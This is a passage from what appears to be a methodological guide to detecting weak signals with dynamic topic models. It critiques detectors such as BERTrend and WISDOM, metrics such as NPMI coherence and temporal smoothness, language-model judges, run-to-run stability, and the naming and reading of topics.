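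Another drawback of the percentile cut-offs is that they only rank topics against one another, so they can't show that a period was quiet. About half of the pooled popularity values lie above the median by definition, so some topics will normally rank as strong even in a week when little happens. If every topic had ten times as many documents, the labels would be identical. Yoon's medians have the same drawback. Boutaleb and colleagues defend relative cut-offs because they adapt to the size and pace of a corpus, which is true and useful.

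The labels also depend on the merging threshold. Boutaleb and colleagues found that at 0.5 or 0.6, too many topics merged into a few very large ones, which made the percentiles unstable from one slice to the next. At 0.8 or more, the output split into many tiny signals. They chose 0.7 after testing values on the same kinds of text they later analysed, and they advise adjusting the settings for other corpora. Varying the window length from 2 to 30 days made little difference.

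### Runs on news and papers

The first of the two BERTrend corpora held 184,811 *New York Times* articles from January 2019 to January 2023, divided into two-day slices. BERTrend found 10 to 20 weak signals per slice. A person could manage that list every other day, but it adds up to between 1,800 and 3,700 labels a year, many of which may repeat the same topic.

The COVID-19 outbreak appeared as a new topic in January 2020, first as a weak signal and within days as a strong one. Around March, the topic's popularity began to fall and became less stable because the newspaper's articles on particular aspects of the pandemic were being grouped under new topics. An analyst who followed only the original topic would have concluded that coverage of the pandemic was declining when it was coming to dominate the news.

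The second corpus consisted of 367,248 abstracts of computer science papers from 2017 to 2023, divided into weekly slices. It consistently produced more weak signals than the news did. One concerned "attention", a technique that lets a neural network weigh the parts of its input differently. This topic went from weak to strong after a paper introduced the transformer, a design built on attention, in June 2017. Papers on older recurrent networks declined.

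Boutaleb and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to interpret. The examples show that the curves follow known events, but an analyst in May 2017 would have seen "attention" in a long list of weak signals, and nothing in the label would have singled it out.

### Topics defined by an expert

BERTrend also lets an expert describe a subject in advance. The software compares every document with the description and collects those whose similarity exceeds a low threshold. Because it compares documents individually, it can collect relevant ones before they form a cluster.

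In a test, Boutaleb and colleagues used the description "Diseases, Outbreaks, Illnesses, Viruses" with a threshold of 0.45. This flagged an article of 6 January 2020 about a mysterious pneumonia-like virus, 12 days before the fully automatic method detected the topic. It also flagged a November 2019 article about Colorado schools closing because of a virus, though that virus may have been unrelated to the pandemic.

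The 12-day result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers wrote the description years after the outbreak, when everyone knew to look for a virus. Newspapers also print articles about disease all the time, so catching the first relevant one does not mean recognising that it matters. A stricter test would have experts write fifty such descriptions beforehand, covering wars, bank failures and many other events, and then count all the false alarms they produce.

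Even so, an expert-defined topic is worth adding if a foresight team knows what it is worried about. An insurer could describe "a person controlling a car from a distance" and collect relevant texts whether they use "teleoperation", "remote driving" or another term. Such a topic won't reveal a subject that nobody thought to describe, so the team still needs the automatic search.

### Short-lived signals in WISDOM

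A second topic-based detector, from Canadian government researchers, is closer to Yoon's maps. *WISDOM* (Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier, 2024; published in the *Journal of Informetrics* in 2026) plots each topic's average share against the growth of that share. The dividing lines are the mean share and zero growth, so a weak signal is a topic whose share is below average but growing.

The researchers tested WISDOM on 9,046 papers about underwater sensing, published between 2004 and 2021. They used BERTopic to cluster all the papers together into 73 topics, then drew a separate map for each of three six-year periods. Eighteen topics were weak signals in at least one period, but only one, "underwater imaging", was a weak signal in two consecutive periods. No weak signal later became strong, including the 15 that were no longer weak signals in the last period.

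Chance is one explanation for this turnover. Of the 73 topics, 42 had 30 papers or fewer over the 18 years, as did 13 of the 18 weak signals. The smallest weak signal had only 12, or about four per period. With so few papers, one research group finishing a project can turn growth into decline. The yearly keywords are just as unstable. In 2015, the top words for the topic "China's Military Modernization" were "chick", "parent" and "young".

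But real signals can be short-lived, as Hiltunen allowed, and research on a question may end because it has been answered. A topic might also grow for six years and then level off at a higher share, moving into the "well known but not strong" quadrant. That would be a successful early warning, although anyone counting only the signals that became strong would record it as a failure. Six-year periods may also split a longer rise in two.

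The strong signals also call for caution. Four of the five had 25 papers or fewer in total, while the largest topic, with 839 papers, was labelled "well known but not strong" throughout. These results fit poorly with the idea that strong signals are established, widely visible subjects, and suggest that the labels depend heavily on how the software averages a topic's share.

An analyst can estimate how much of such a result is chance by keeping the topics, shuffling the dates among the documents, and recomputing the map. This takes little computation because BERTopic ignores dates when it clusters a whole corpus, so the topics don't need to be refitted. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times shows how many weak signals the rule finds when there are no trends. If the real dates produce 18 and the shuffled ones typically produce 16, there is little reason to trust the list. The shuffled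 maps also show how much apparent growth a topic of each size can reach by chance.

The problem persists in larger corpora because they also produce more topics. *Emerging and established topics in drone research* (Hladchenko, 2026) applied WISDOM's rule to 65,036 papers and got 468 topics, of which 154 were weak signals and 57 were strong. The weak ones averaged about 31 papers each over six years, or five a year. A topic that small has a fair chance of appearing to grow even if its true share is constant. In both studies, about 47% of the papers were outliers, so they were left off the map.

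Whether a topic counts as a weak signal also depends on the width of the time slices. *AutoCluster, AutoTopicModeling, AutoTrendAnalysis* (2026) applied an automated pipeline to computer science papers and found that the topic "Neural Network Architecture" was a weak signal in weekly data but a strong one in yearly data. Reports of weak signals should therefore state the slice width along with the thresholds.

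### Why signals and noise look alike

Boutaleb and colleagues admit that relying on popularity alone is not ideal because "both weak and noise signals behave very similarly". They add that people disagree about what counts as a weak signal, and that standard topic-model scores can't show whether a detection was correct.

In *How to detect novelty in textual data streams?*, Christophe, Velcin and colleagues (2019) distinguish novelty, which grows into a strong signal, from noise, which stays weak. On that definition, a detector that uses only a topic's counts to date can at best estimate how often topics with a similar history go on to grow, whichever formula it uses.

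Few small topics ever come to matter, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 small topics will eventually matter. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 8 topics that matter and 99 that don't. Fewer than one in thirteen of its warnings would be right. Halving the rate of wrong flags would raise that share to only about one in seven.

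Slow growth makes weak signals even harder to detect. Christophe and colleagues generated artificial texts in which nine topics stayed constant and a tenth appeared gradually, suddenly or in cycles. They tested how the speed of growth affected two of their detectors, and both did better when the new topic grew quickly. Both were designed to find sudden events, whereas the literature on a new technology may take years to grow.

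Some early patterns can at least be ruled out. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, worked backwards from 25 established topics in artificial intelligence, looking for research directions that had preceded them between 2019 and 2023. They kept a candidate only if it passed four tests:

- Its frequency rose roughly exponentially from some starting year.
- The growth lasted until 2023 instead of collapsing after a spike.
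- The candidate was faint before its starting year.
- Its frequency in 2024 was at least 1.2 times its earlier peak.

An analyst at the end of 2023 could have applied the first three tests, which would remove many brief spikes and old subjects. The fourth requires knowledge of what happened later. Even with this hindsight, only 66 of the 125 candidates that passed remained after two of the researchers reviewed them for relevance and evidence. Seven of the 25 established topics had no confirmed signal.

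The fourth test may also be easier to pass than it looks. Zhou and colleagues measured the earlier frequencies by matching abstracts, but they measured the 2024 frequency by counting papers that cited a candidate's early papers. The switch let them follow ideas whose names had changed, but a paper cites many more ideas than its abstract mentions, so part of the rise in 2024 could come from the change of measure.

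Their starting list shows how much the label "weak signal" depends on the observer. The 25 topics came from the JRC's catalogue of weak signals and included large language models, which Zhou and colleagues treated in 2024 as a mature topic with weak signals to discover within it.

Language models given the topic names recovered few of the 66 signals. The best system scored 10.1% on F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of signals it found. Two annotators judged 57% and 49% of a sample of the answers that matched none of the 66 to be plausible weak signals. The reference list may therefore be incomplete, but plausible-sounding signals are also easy to produce. *BackTrend* left topic-model detectors for later work.

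### Detectors that use more than counts

If counts can't separate signals from noise, other evidence might. In *Early Identification of Emerging Research Topics through Weak Signal Analysis* (2026), Tang, Xu and colleagues combine several kinds of source, which they say improves accuracy and coverage. Other studies look for signals among outliers. *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that outliers in two news corpora tended to join coherent topics later, and *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026) examines which ones do.

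A more radical approach looks for facts that don't fit the prevailing story. *C-Unseen* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2026) first turns the texts into short factual statements. For each period, a language model summarises the main story and picks out statements in tension with it. It then compares these with the oddities from earlier periods and raises an alert only if a new one builds on an earlier one. For example, a robotaxi firm might announce that its cars need no human help, and later advertise for remote operators. If a regulator then asked how many cars each operator controls, the question would make the job advertisement more meaningful.

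Lairgi and colleagues tested the method on 773 facts about OpenAI, nearly all from its Wikipedia page, divided into 11 yearly slices. The detectors had to give early warning of five events, including the removal of the chief executive in 2023 and a move into defence work in 2025. A detection counted as correct if it came before the event and shared enough distinctive words with the known early signs. The comparison included BEAM, which looks for changing patterns in networks.

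| Detector | Detections | Correct, one shared word | Events caught | Correct, three shared words | Events caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon's keywords | 311 | 3% | 3 of 5 | n/a | n/a |
| BERTrend | 45 | 16% | 4.2 of 5 | 4% | 1.4 of 5 |
| BEAM | 19 | 79% | 3 of 5 | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| C-Unseen | 50 | 44% | 5 of 5 | 16% | 4.2 of 5 |

The figures for BERTrend and C-Unseen are averages over five runs. Yoon's method can't meet the stricter standard because it returns one word at a time. C-Unseen did best under that standard, but about five in six of its detections were wrong. It gave one year's warning on average. BERTrend gave 1.7 years on average, but for only one or two events per run.

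Five events at one organisation are too few to rank the detectors with confidence, and C-Unseen's developers built the test. They added 16 facts by hand because Wikipedia lacked them, and they sorted facts by the year of the event, so a fact could appear in 2017 even if nobody recorded it until later. The test used a few hundred facts in yearly slices, whereas BERTrend was built for fast, high-volume streams. The language model might already have known OpenAI's history, but replacing all the names with invented ones barely changed C-Unseen's scores. C-Unseen currently puts a whole slice into one prompt, so it would need changing before it could handle a large corpus.

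## Checking the quality of topics and their paths

A weak-signal detector depends on the topics it counts. If a topic mixes two subjects, a rise in its share could come from either. No corpus comes with a list of its correct topics, so researchers use scores meant to track quality indirectly. Most assess the word lists within a time slice, and a few measure how the lists change from one slice to the next.

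### Held-out likelihood and word intrusion

The oldest score is held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model assigns to documents it has never seen. Blei and Lafferty used it to compare models on the next year's *Science* articles. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each word, so lower is better. Suppose text C of the toy corpus ("camera", "pedestrian", "crash") is a new document. The three words had a probability of 0.0042 under its own mixture, which gives a perplexity of 6.2. The perplexity is 12.3 under text D's mixture, which is worse than guessing at random from the eight-word vocabulary.

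Common words dominate the calculation, so a model can score well without having topics that anyone can understand. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, measured understanding directly with the word-intrusion task:

1. Take a topic's most probable words, usually four or five.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the words and ask several people which one doesn't belong.
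4. Score the topic by the fraction of people who pick the intruder.

For the toy sensing topic, people might see "camera, crash, insurer, lidar, pedestrian, sensor". Most would probably pick "insurer" as the word that doesn't belong. If the topic's words were unrelated, people would have to guess, and one in six would be right.

Chang and colleagues found that models with higher held-out likelihood could have less meaningful topics, which weakened the case for choosing a model by likelihood alone. Having people judge every model's topics is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for an automated score that would match human judgments.

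### Coherence and diversity

They settled on coherence. The usual version is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

NPMI(*a*, *b*) = ln(*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))) / −ln *P*(*a*, *b*)

Here *P*(*a*) is the fraction of documents that contain word *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the fraction that contain both words. Suppose "lidar" is in 10% of documents, "sensor" is in 20%, and both are in 6%. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in 2% of documents, so they occur together three times as often as expected. The score is ln 3 / −ln 0.06 = 1.10 / 2.81 ≈ 0.39.

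The scale runs from −1 for words that never occur together, through 0 for unrelated words, to 1 for words that occur only together. A topic's coherence is normally the average over all pairs of its top words, which makes 45 pairs for ten words. Many studies count two words as occurring together only if they are within about ten words of each other, and often take these counts from a separate reference corpus such as Wikipedia.

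NPMI is highest for words that occur only with each other, however rare they are. If a corpus of 6,000 articles contains three copies of one agency story about a crash, and the driver's surname and the street name occur nowhere else, those two words get the maximum score of 1. Synonyms score low because writers tend to use only one of them. In the earlier example where each text used a single name for self-driving cars, "driverless car" and "robotaxi" would score −1, although a good topic would contain both.

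Diversity measures how much the topics differ from one another. It is the number of different words in all the top-word lists, divided by the total length of the lists. The toy model's two five-word lists share "crash" and "pedestrian", so they contain eight different words, for a diversity of 8/10, or 0.8. The score detects near-copies, such as the three overlapping topics about Donald Trump and Washington politics in the *New York Times* output. But sharing "crash" also lowers the score, even though crashes belong to both subjects.

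Published definitions of topic diversity differ on whether high or low scores are better. *Experimental Evaluation of Dynamic Topic Modeling Algorithms* (Onah, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in which values near zero mean that topics share no words, and another in which values near one mean this.

### The dispute over automated scores

The case for coherence rested largely on a 2014 study by Lau and colleagues, which found that coherence correlated with human judgements of older models. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) checked whether this held for neural models. They first surveyed 40 papers that introduced such models and claimed better coherence. None of the papers included human judgements of the topics. Only about a quarter clearly stated which reference corpus was used, and a similar share included multiple runs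 or significance tests.

They then fitted LDA and two neural models to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics each, and recruited at least 15 crowd workers per topic. Some workers looked for intruders and others rated how related the words were on a three-point scale. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. Workers found intruders more easily in that model's topics, but they gave LDA's topics higher ratings.

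The rank correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48 depending on the task and corpora, where 1 would mean that both put the topics in the same order. Hoyle and colleagues also simulated comparisons between models by drawing random sets of topics. Even with the best automated scores, about a fifth of the differences that looked significant did not match a meaningful difference in human judgement.

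Obscure vocabulary was part of the problem. A topic of stock-market abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr" had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about New York's city government, with words like "city", "mayor" and "state", had an NPMI of 0.09, but every worker found its intruder. The human task has a weakness too, since only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which accurately described the newspaper's property listings.

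*Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* (Doogan and Buntine, 2021) used a task closer to what analysts do. Four experts tried to label 390 topics from tweets about Australian politics. No coherence score correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic. The experts could not label the list "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", though it had the ninth-highest NPMI coherence score of 60 topics.

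A topic's word list can be easy to label and still suggest the wrong subject. The experts labelled one list, which included "law", "bill", "gun" and "control", as "Gun control", but two experts who read the topic's leading tweets labelled them "Foreign Interference Act". No score computed from the word list could have revealed this mismatch, so it is worth reading some documents from every topic that matters to a study.

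Coherence scores and human judgements still disagree with newer tools. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six methods to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and collected nearly 4,000 judgements from ten philosophy students. They measured coherence with C_V, which is related to NPMI and also compares words by the other words they appear with. Top2Vec, another embedding-based method, had the best coherence (0.72 to 0.80) but the worst word-intrusion result, with 69% of answers correct. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62) and the best word-intrusion result, with 90% correct.

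The same study introduced a human counterpart to diversity, called topic word mixing. People see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. The mixed sets combine the top four words from each of two very similar topics, so the task is hard, and agreement between the students was only fair. Top2Vec did best, as expected from its near-perfect diversity. Diversity may therefore be a better guide to human judgement than coherence, although this result comes from one corpus and the margins of error were wide.

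For a foresight study, coherence is probably most useful for finding suspicious topics to inspect. A difference of a few hundredths in coherence between two models is a poor reason to prefer one.

### Scoring a topic's path

All these scores look at one slice at a time. If somebody swapped the topic numbers around in every slice, so that "sensing" in 2016 continued as "liability" in 2017, none of them would change. James, Nagda and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Dynamic Topic Models*, proposed two scores for the path between slices:

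- **Temporal coherence** applies the NPMI formula to pairs made of one top word from a slice and one from the next.
- **Temporal smoothness** is, for neighbouring slices, the fraction of a topic's top words that recur in the next slice.

Multiplying temporal coherence by smoothness gives temporal topic quality. High smoothness with low temporal coherence suggests that a meaningless list of words keeps repeating. Low smoothness with high temporal coherence suggests that the vocabulary changed while the subject stayed the same. Smoothness can't be high if the words have changed, yet Onah and colleagues interpret high smoothness with low coherence as a shift in vocabulary.

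James and colleagues tested the new scores by shuffling the topics within each slice. With the 2006 model, smoothness fell from 0.94–0.96 to 0.07–0.09, and temporal coherence fell to zero. Coherence and diversity within each year did not change. The new scores therefore detect broken paths. As Li and Kogut point out, they don't show whether topics match across corpora, so comparing patents with news needs a separate check.

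The two scores also overlap, so multiplying them probably rewards repetition twice. As the formula is written, a word that stays in the list forms a pair with itself, and that pair scores 1. If all ten top words stay, ten of the hundred pairs are self-pairs, and they raise the average by nearly 0.1. This closely fits the published figures for NeurIPS conference papers, where the 2006 model's coherence was 0.08 within years and 0.17 between them.

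### Why smoothness flatters some models

A smooth path can come from the texts or from the model's assumptions. The 2006 model assumes small random steps, so it tends to produce gradual change even when the vocabulary changes abruptly. If the drift variance were zero, the word lists would never change and the smoothness score would be 1, its maximum. Errors such as the premature appearance of "covid" in 2017 can also raise the score, because they make the change to later years look more gradual.

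In the published comparison, the 2006 model had a smoothness of 0.94 to 0.96, far above the 0.60 to 0.82 of the dynamic embedded topic model, but their average topic quality within years differed by only about 0.01. These figures show that the 2006 model's topics change more slowly, but not which model follows the documents better.

Smoothness can also miss the change an analyst is looking for. In the toy sensing topic, "camera" overtook "lidar" between 2014 and 2018, but the five most probable words were the same in both years. Smoothness is 1 because the score ignores the order and probabilities of those words.

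An analyst can plant a sudden change in the texts to distinguish their effect on a topic's path from that of the model's assumptions. For example, the analyst can replace "lidar" with an invented word in every text from 2018 onwards and refit the model. If the invented word appears in the topic's word list for 2017, or "lidar" remains in later lists, the model is smoothing over a real break in the texts.

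### What people made of the paths

James and colleagues also compared their scores with human ratings. They showed 18 crowd workers per task the top words of randomly chosen topics at five equally spaced dates, and asked how related the words were and how smooth the transitions were. The first three columns below give each score's rank correlation with the matching human rating, and the last two show how well the raters agreed.

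| Corpus | Temporal coherence | Ordinary coherence, averaged over time | Temporal smoothness | Rater agreement on relatedness | Rater agreement on smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS papers | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| *New York Times* | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| United Nations debates | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Temporal coherence matched the raters' judgements of relatedness much better than ordinary coherence did, but the raters barely agreed with one another, so there was only a weak common judgement to compare any score with. The result for smoothness is stronger, and shows that the score measures what people notice in a series of word lists, which is whether the words stay similar. The raters didn't read the documents, so they couldn't say whether a smooth series described the documents accurately.

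### Language models as judges

Large language models are a cheaper substitute for human raters. *Model Directions, Not Words (2025)*, for instance, used GPT-4.1 to rate topics on a three-point scale and look for intruders. A language model can also recognise that "driverless car" and "robotaxi" belong together even if no document contains both, a case where NPMI fails.

A language model's reliability as a judge should be measured for each use. *ProxAnn (2025)* sensibly proposes that the model should ideally be indistinguishable from a human annotator, and estimates the probability that it is at least as reliable as one. Agreement among several models doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a mistake. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges (2025)*, several models judged themes in text and generally agreed more with one another than with people. Some of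 them rated themes as fully matching where people had noticed missing details.

James and colleagues warn that a language model evaluates a specialised corpus poorly if its training included nothing similar. This is a problem for foresight because the newest terms in a corpus are the most interesting, and a language model is least likely to have seen them.

### The 2026 test of both kinds of score

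Karakkaparambil James (2026), in *When Lexical Change Misleads*, tested traditional and language-model scores on topics whose words change over time. The topics came from the 2006 model and the continual neural topic model. The author had helped to create the neural model and the 2024 scores. Each model supplied 20 topics from each of three corpora (*New York Times* articles, computer science records from the DBLP bibliography, and arXiv preprints), for 120 in total.

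Three annotators saw each topic's words at three dates, such as 1987, 1997 and 2007 for the newspaper. They answered five questions on a five-point scale, giving 1,800 judgements. The two questions that matter most here are whether the words were coherent across neighbouring dates and how similar in meaning the topic's beginning and end were.

The study's automated measures were temporal coherence and a similarity score from GPT-5.5. The language model received the top words at different dates, wrote a short description of each theme, and scored their similarity from 1 to 5. It was instructed not to lower the score for new vocabulary if the subject was the same. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the matching human judgement.

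| Model | Corpus | Temporal coherence | Language-model similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual model | *New York Times* | −0.256 | 0.609 |
| Continual model | DBLP | 0.425 | 0.721 |
| Continual model | arXiv | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| 2006 model | *New York Times* | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| 2006 model | DBLP | 0.614 | −0.086 |
| 2006 model | arXiv | 0.007 | −0.190 |

Temporal coherence agreed fairly well with human judgments in four settings, showed no agreement in a fifth, and tended to run opposite to them in the sixth. The language model did consistently well on the continual model's topics but was unreliable on the 2006 model's topics. The two columns correspond to different questions, so comparing them doesn't show which score is better.

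The reliability of a score seems to depend on the model and corpus, although the individual correlations are rough because each row has only 20 topics. A correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.8, and the −0.256 is not significantly different from zero. But if the true correlation were the same in all six settings, a spread as wide as that of temporal coherence would occur only about 3% or 4% of the time, and one as wide as the language model's less than 1% of the time.

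It is unclear why the language model failed on the 2006 model's topics. Those topics may change so little that most have nearly the same similarity, though the study doesn't test this. If so, the ranking would depend on tiny differences, and people and language models could easily disagree about them.

Karakkaparambil James also divided each set of 20 topics by how much their words had changed, into seven with low change, seven with medium and six with high. Some correlations within these groups were strong. For the continual model on the newspaper, temporal coherence had a correlation of −0.786 among low-change topics. For the 2006 model on DBLP, it reached 0.898 among medium-change topics. But one unusual topic can greatly change a correlation based on only six or seven, and there are 36 possible subgroup correlations, of which one or two would look significant by chance.

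Pooling the subgroups across models and corpora gives steadier figures. The language model's correlation with human judgements was 0.556 for low-change topics, 0.405 for medium and 0.294 for high, and the last was not statistically significant. This is a problem for foresight, because analysts would most like a reliable judge for topics whose vocabulary changes fast. The study suggests that such topics may themselves be ambiguous. BERTilda's annotators similarly often disagreed about splits and merges.

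It recommends reporting coherence, similarity of meaning and the amount of word change side by side instead of combining them into one number. A topic with low coherence, high similarity and a lot of word change may be a subject that has acquired new vocabulary. A topic low in both coherence and similarity is more likely to be an artefact of fitting the model.

### How much the topics change between runs

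Even a topic with good scores may disappear when the analyst runs the model again. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization (2017)* fitted seven topics to *New York Times* articles 100 times from random starting points, using LDA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which breaks a table of word weights into topics. Even with 100 terms per topic, the term lists differed between runs by an average of 0.19 for LDA and 0.23 for NMF, where 0 would mean identical lists. The order of each topic's leading documents changed too. Egger puts the agreement between runs of standard tools at about 0.72 on the adjusted Rand index, but uses this figure to argue for a rival tool.

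Other corpora give steadier results. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (2025)* reports consistently high stability, even with more than 25 topics. Adding topics does not always reduce stability, either. *The Differential Meaning of Models (2025)* compared LDA fits with different random seeds and found that the seed mattered most with five topics and least with 200. Analysts therefore have to measure stability on their own corpus.

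Other researchers cannot check a published result without the seed and settings. *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora (2018)* describes an attempt to replicate a topic model used in research evaluation. Those attempting it enquired and were told that reproducing the model "would be practically impossible", partly because the random seed might not be known.

Preparing the text differently also changes the topics. Doogan and Buntine made three versions of their tweets, with and without the most common hashtags and account names. With 60 LDA topics, the experts' chance-corrected agreement on labels was 0.58 for the version with neither and 0.51 for each of the other two. Whether LDA or the model compared with it did better sometimes depended on the version. Hoyle and colleagues found that 30% of the papers they surveyed prepared their own datasets inconsistently, which makes it hard to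 tell whether better results come from the model or the preparation.

### Choosing the number of topics

Many analysts fit models with different numbers of topics and keep the one with the highest coherence. Doogan and Buntine show that this choice can depend on the reference corpus used to calculate coherence. For the same tweets and models, NPMI peaked at 60 topics when they computed it from Wikipedia and at 10 when they used Australian news articles. The experts generally agreed more on labels as the number of topics rose.

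*Repeatability is not recovery* reports a similar problem in artificial corpora generated from ten topics. When the true topics overlapped, as real ones do, NPMI was generally highest with fewer than ten, probably because broad topics made of common, related words look coherent. Disagreement between repeated runs was a better guide to the true number. It often dipped or levelled off near ten, though this pattern was weakest when the topics overlapped most.

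Choosing the number of topics by stability can still hide weak signals. The COVID-19 study chose 20 topics based on its stability analysis, but with 40 it found separate topics for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells. The shorter list might be better for summarising the field, but the longer one would be more useful for finding small new subjects. Prouteau and colleagues likewise advise choosing the number to suit the purpose, with perhaps 10 to 25 topics for a general map and more for narrow themes.

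### Refit, match and count

Counting how often a new topic or split recurs across random seeds works for trends too. For a corpus of moderate size, the procedure could be:

1. **Refit.** Choose three plausible numbers of topics, such as 30, 40 and 60, and fit the model with ten random seeds for each. Repeat a few fits with a different vocabulary threshold and with a random 90% of the documents, since changing only the seed doesn't test either.
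2. **Match.** Take one fit as the reference and find the most similar topic in each of the others. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of different words in both. Lists of ten that share eight words score 8/12, or 0.67. Compare the lists slice by slice and average the results, because two topics can agree in 2024 and differ in 2014.
3. **Count.** Fix a minimum similarity, say 0.5, and record how many fits contain the topic. In those that do, record whether its share rises and by how much.
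4. **Report.** Present a trend only if the topic recurs in most fits and its share moves the same way in nearly all of them. Give the range as well as the average.

When both sets have the same number of topics, each topic should have only one partner. *Repeatability is not recovery* paired the most similar topics first and found that a more elaborate search for the best overall pairing made little difference. When the numbers differ, one broad topic may correspond to two narrow ones, so the analyst should add up the narrow topics' shares before comparing trends.

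These invented results from 30 fits show how the counts might guide a report on self-driving cars:

| Topic | Fits that contain it | Fits in which its share rises | Change in share, 2018 to 2024 | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | 27 of 30 | 27 of 27 | +1.1 to +1.9 points | A rising topic |
| Robotaxi fares | 25 of 30 | 14 of 25 | −0.4 to +0.5 points | A stable topic with no clear trend |
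| Cleaning of shared cars | 6 of 30 | 6 of 6 | +0.2 to +0.6 points | No trend yet; read the documents |

A pattern that recurs across fits can still be wrong, because every fit uses the same sources and model assumptions. A gap in the news archive or an overly smooth curve will appear in all 30 fits. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, LDA also recovered the top words of clearly separated topics much better than their full word probabilities. A claim that "camera" has overtaken "lidar" within a topic therefore needs a check against raw word counts, even if the topic is stable.

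The rule also penalizes small topics, which can drop out of a fit because two or three documents moved to other topics. Discarding everything in the last row of the table would remove many of the weak signals that the study is meant to find. It makes more sense to list the unstable topics separately and have someone read their documents, which for a topic of a dozen texts takes less time than another refit.

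## Reading word lists and trend curves

Clients look at a topic's name and curve but rarely at its word probabilities, so a mistake in the name or curve directly affects their decisions.

### Naming a topic

An analyst can name each topic in five steps:

1. Read the topic's most probable words, then its most distinctive ones.
2. Read documents that fit the topic well, and some that barely fit.
3. Write a short name and a sentence on what belongs in the topic and what doesn't.
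4. Ask a second person to name it without seeing the first name or the curve.
5. List the topics that neither person could name, along with their shares.

For LDA's topics, a score called relevance picks out distinctive words, much as class-based TF-IDF does for BERTopic's clusters. Savin, Ott and Konop (2021), in *Tracing the evolution of service robotics*, give a word's probability and its distinctiveness equal weight:

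relevance = ½ ln *p*(*w* | topic) + ½ ln(*p*(*w* | topic) / *p*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w* | topic) is the word's probability within the topic and *p*(*w*) is its probability in the whole corpus. In the toy liability topic, "crash" has a probability of 0.20 and "court" 0.15, but "crash" is also common in the sensing topic. If each topic makes up half the text, "court" scores −0.63 and "crash" −0.66, so "court" ranks higher.

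*ProxAnn* offers a usable routine for the second step. Each annotator reads 15 keywords and seven documents and writes a name. The annotator then reads seven more documents, ranging from a strong fit to almost none, and scores how well each fits the name from 1 to 5. If borderline documents score as high as central ones, the name is probably too broad.

One topic in that study, from summaries of bills in the US Congress, had the top words "vehicle, recorder, motor, retrieved, retrieval". People and a language model gave it names including "Vehicle Data Privacy and Ownership Rights" and "Vehicle Owner and Safety Legislation". These names are similar enough for a rough overview of the bills, but an insurer would draw different conclusions from a rise in privacy law than from a rise in safety law.

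The annotators also agreed less about the bills than about Wikipedia articles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement on LDA's topics was 0.71 for Wikipedia and 0.31 for the bills. Specialists might have agreed more than these crowd workers did, but most foresight corpora are more like the bills than like Wikipedia.

The second person should work blind because people's choice of names is easily influenced. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, asked 36 people to name topics from their top 25 words and explain their choices. Some relied on the first words or the ones they knew best. Others interpreted older topics in light of later events. Participants knew that one topic came from US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, but in 2024 one of them named it after the war then under way between Russia and Ukraine. An analyst who knows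 that robotaxis arrived could just as easily read them into a vague topic from 2014.

A topic's name can also assume the conclusion drawn from its trend curve. Hingmire and colleagues describe an earlier study of language research that named two topics "Classical MT" and "Statistical MT" (MT is machine translation), and then reported a shift from one paradigm to the other. The top words for "Classical MT" were "japanese, method, case, sentence, analysis". If that topic had been named "Japanese translation", the same curves would have been much weaker support for a paradigm shift.

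Language models can propose topic names, but they do better with human supervision. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), a study with 120 participants, found that topics written by language models were easier to read than LDA's word lists but too generic for specialist texts. One tool found only four topics in 2,000 story summaries that a language model had written around 16 themes. The method that worked best on a set of legislative bills had a language model suggest three labels per document, which a person accepted, changed or rejected. After about 50 documents, software extended the labels to the rest. The resulting groups matched the bills' known categories better than LDA's (0.45 against 0.27 on the adjusted Rand index).

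The report should also include topics that analysts cannot name. If these account for 15% of the text, the reader should know that the named topics cover only 85%. Calling them "other technologies" would make them look like a finding.

### Count, share and word probability

A report may use "growth" to mean a rise in topic share, word probability or document count, which is the number of texts about a topic. Suppose a corpus on self-driving cars grows from 200 papers a year to 600, and each paper has 100 counted words.

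| Quantity | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 200 | 600 | 3 times |
| Safety papers (document count) | 40 | 90 | 2.25 times |
| Safety's share of papers (topic share) | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Uses of "simulation" in safety papers | 40 | 270 | 6.75 times |
| Probability of "simulation" within safety | 1% | 3% | 3 times |

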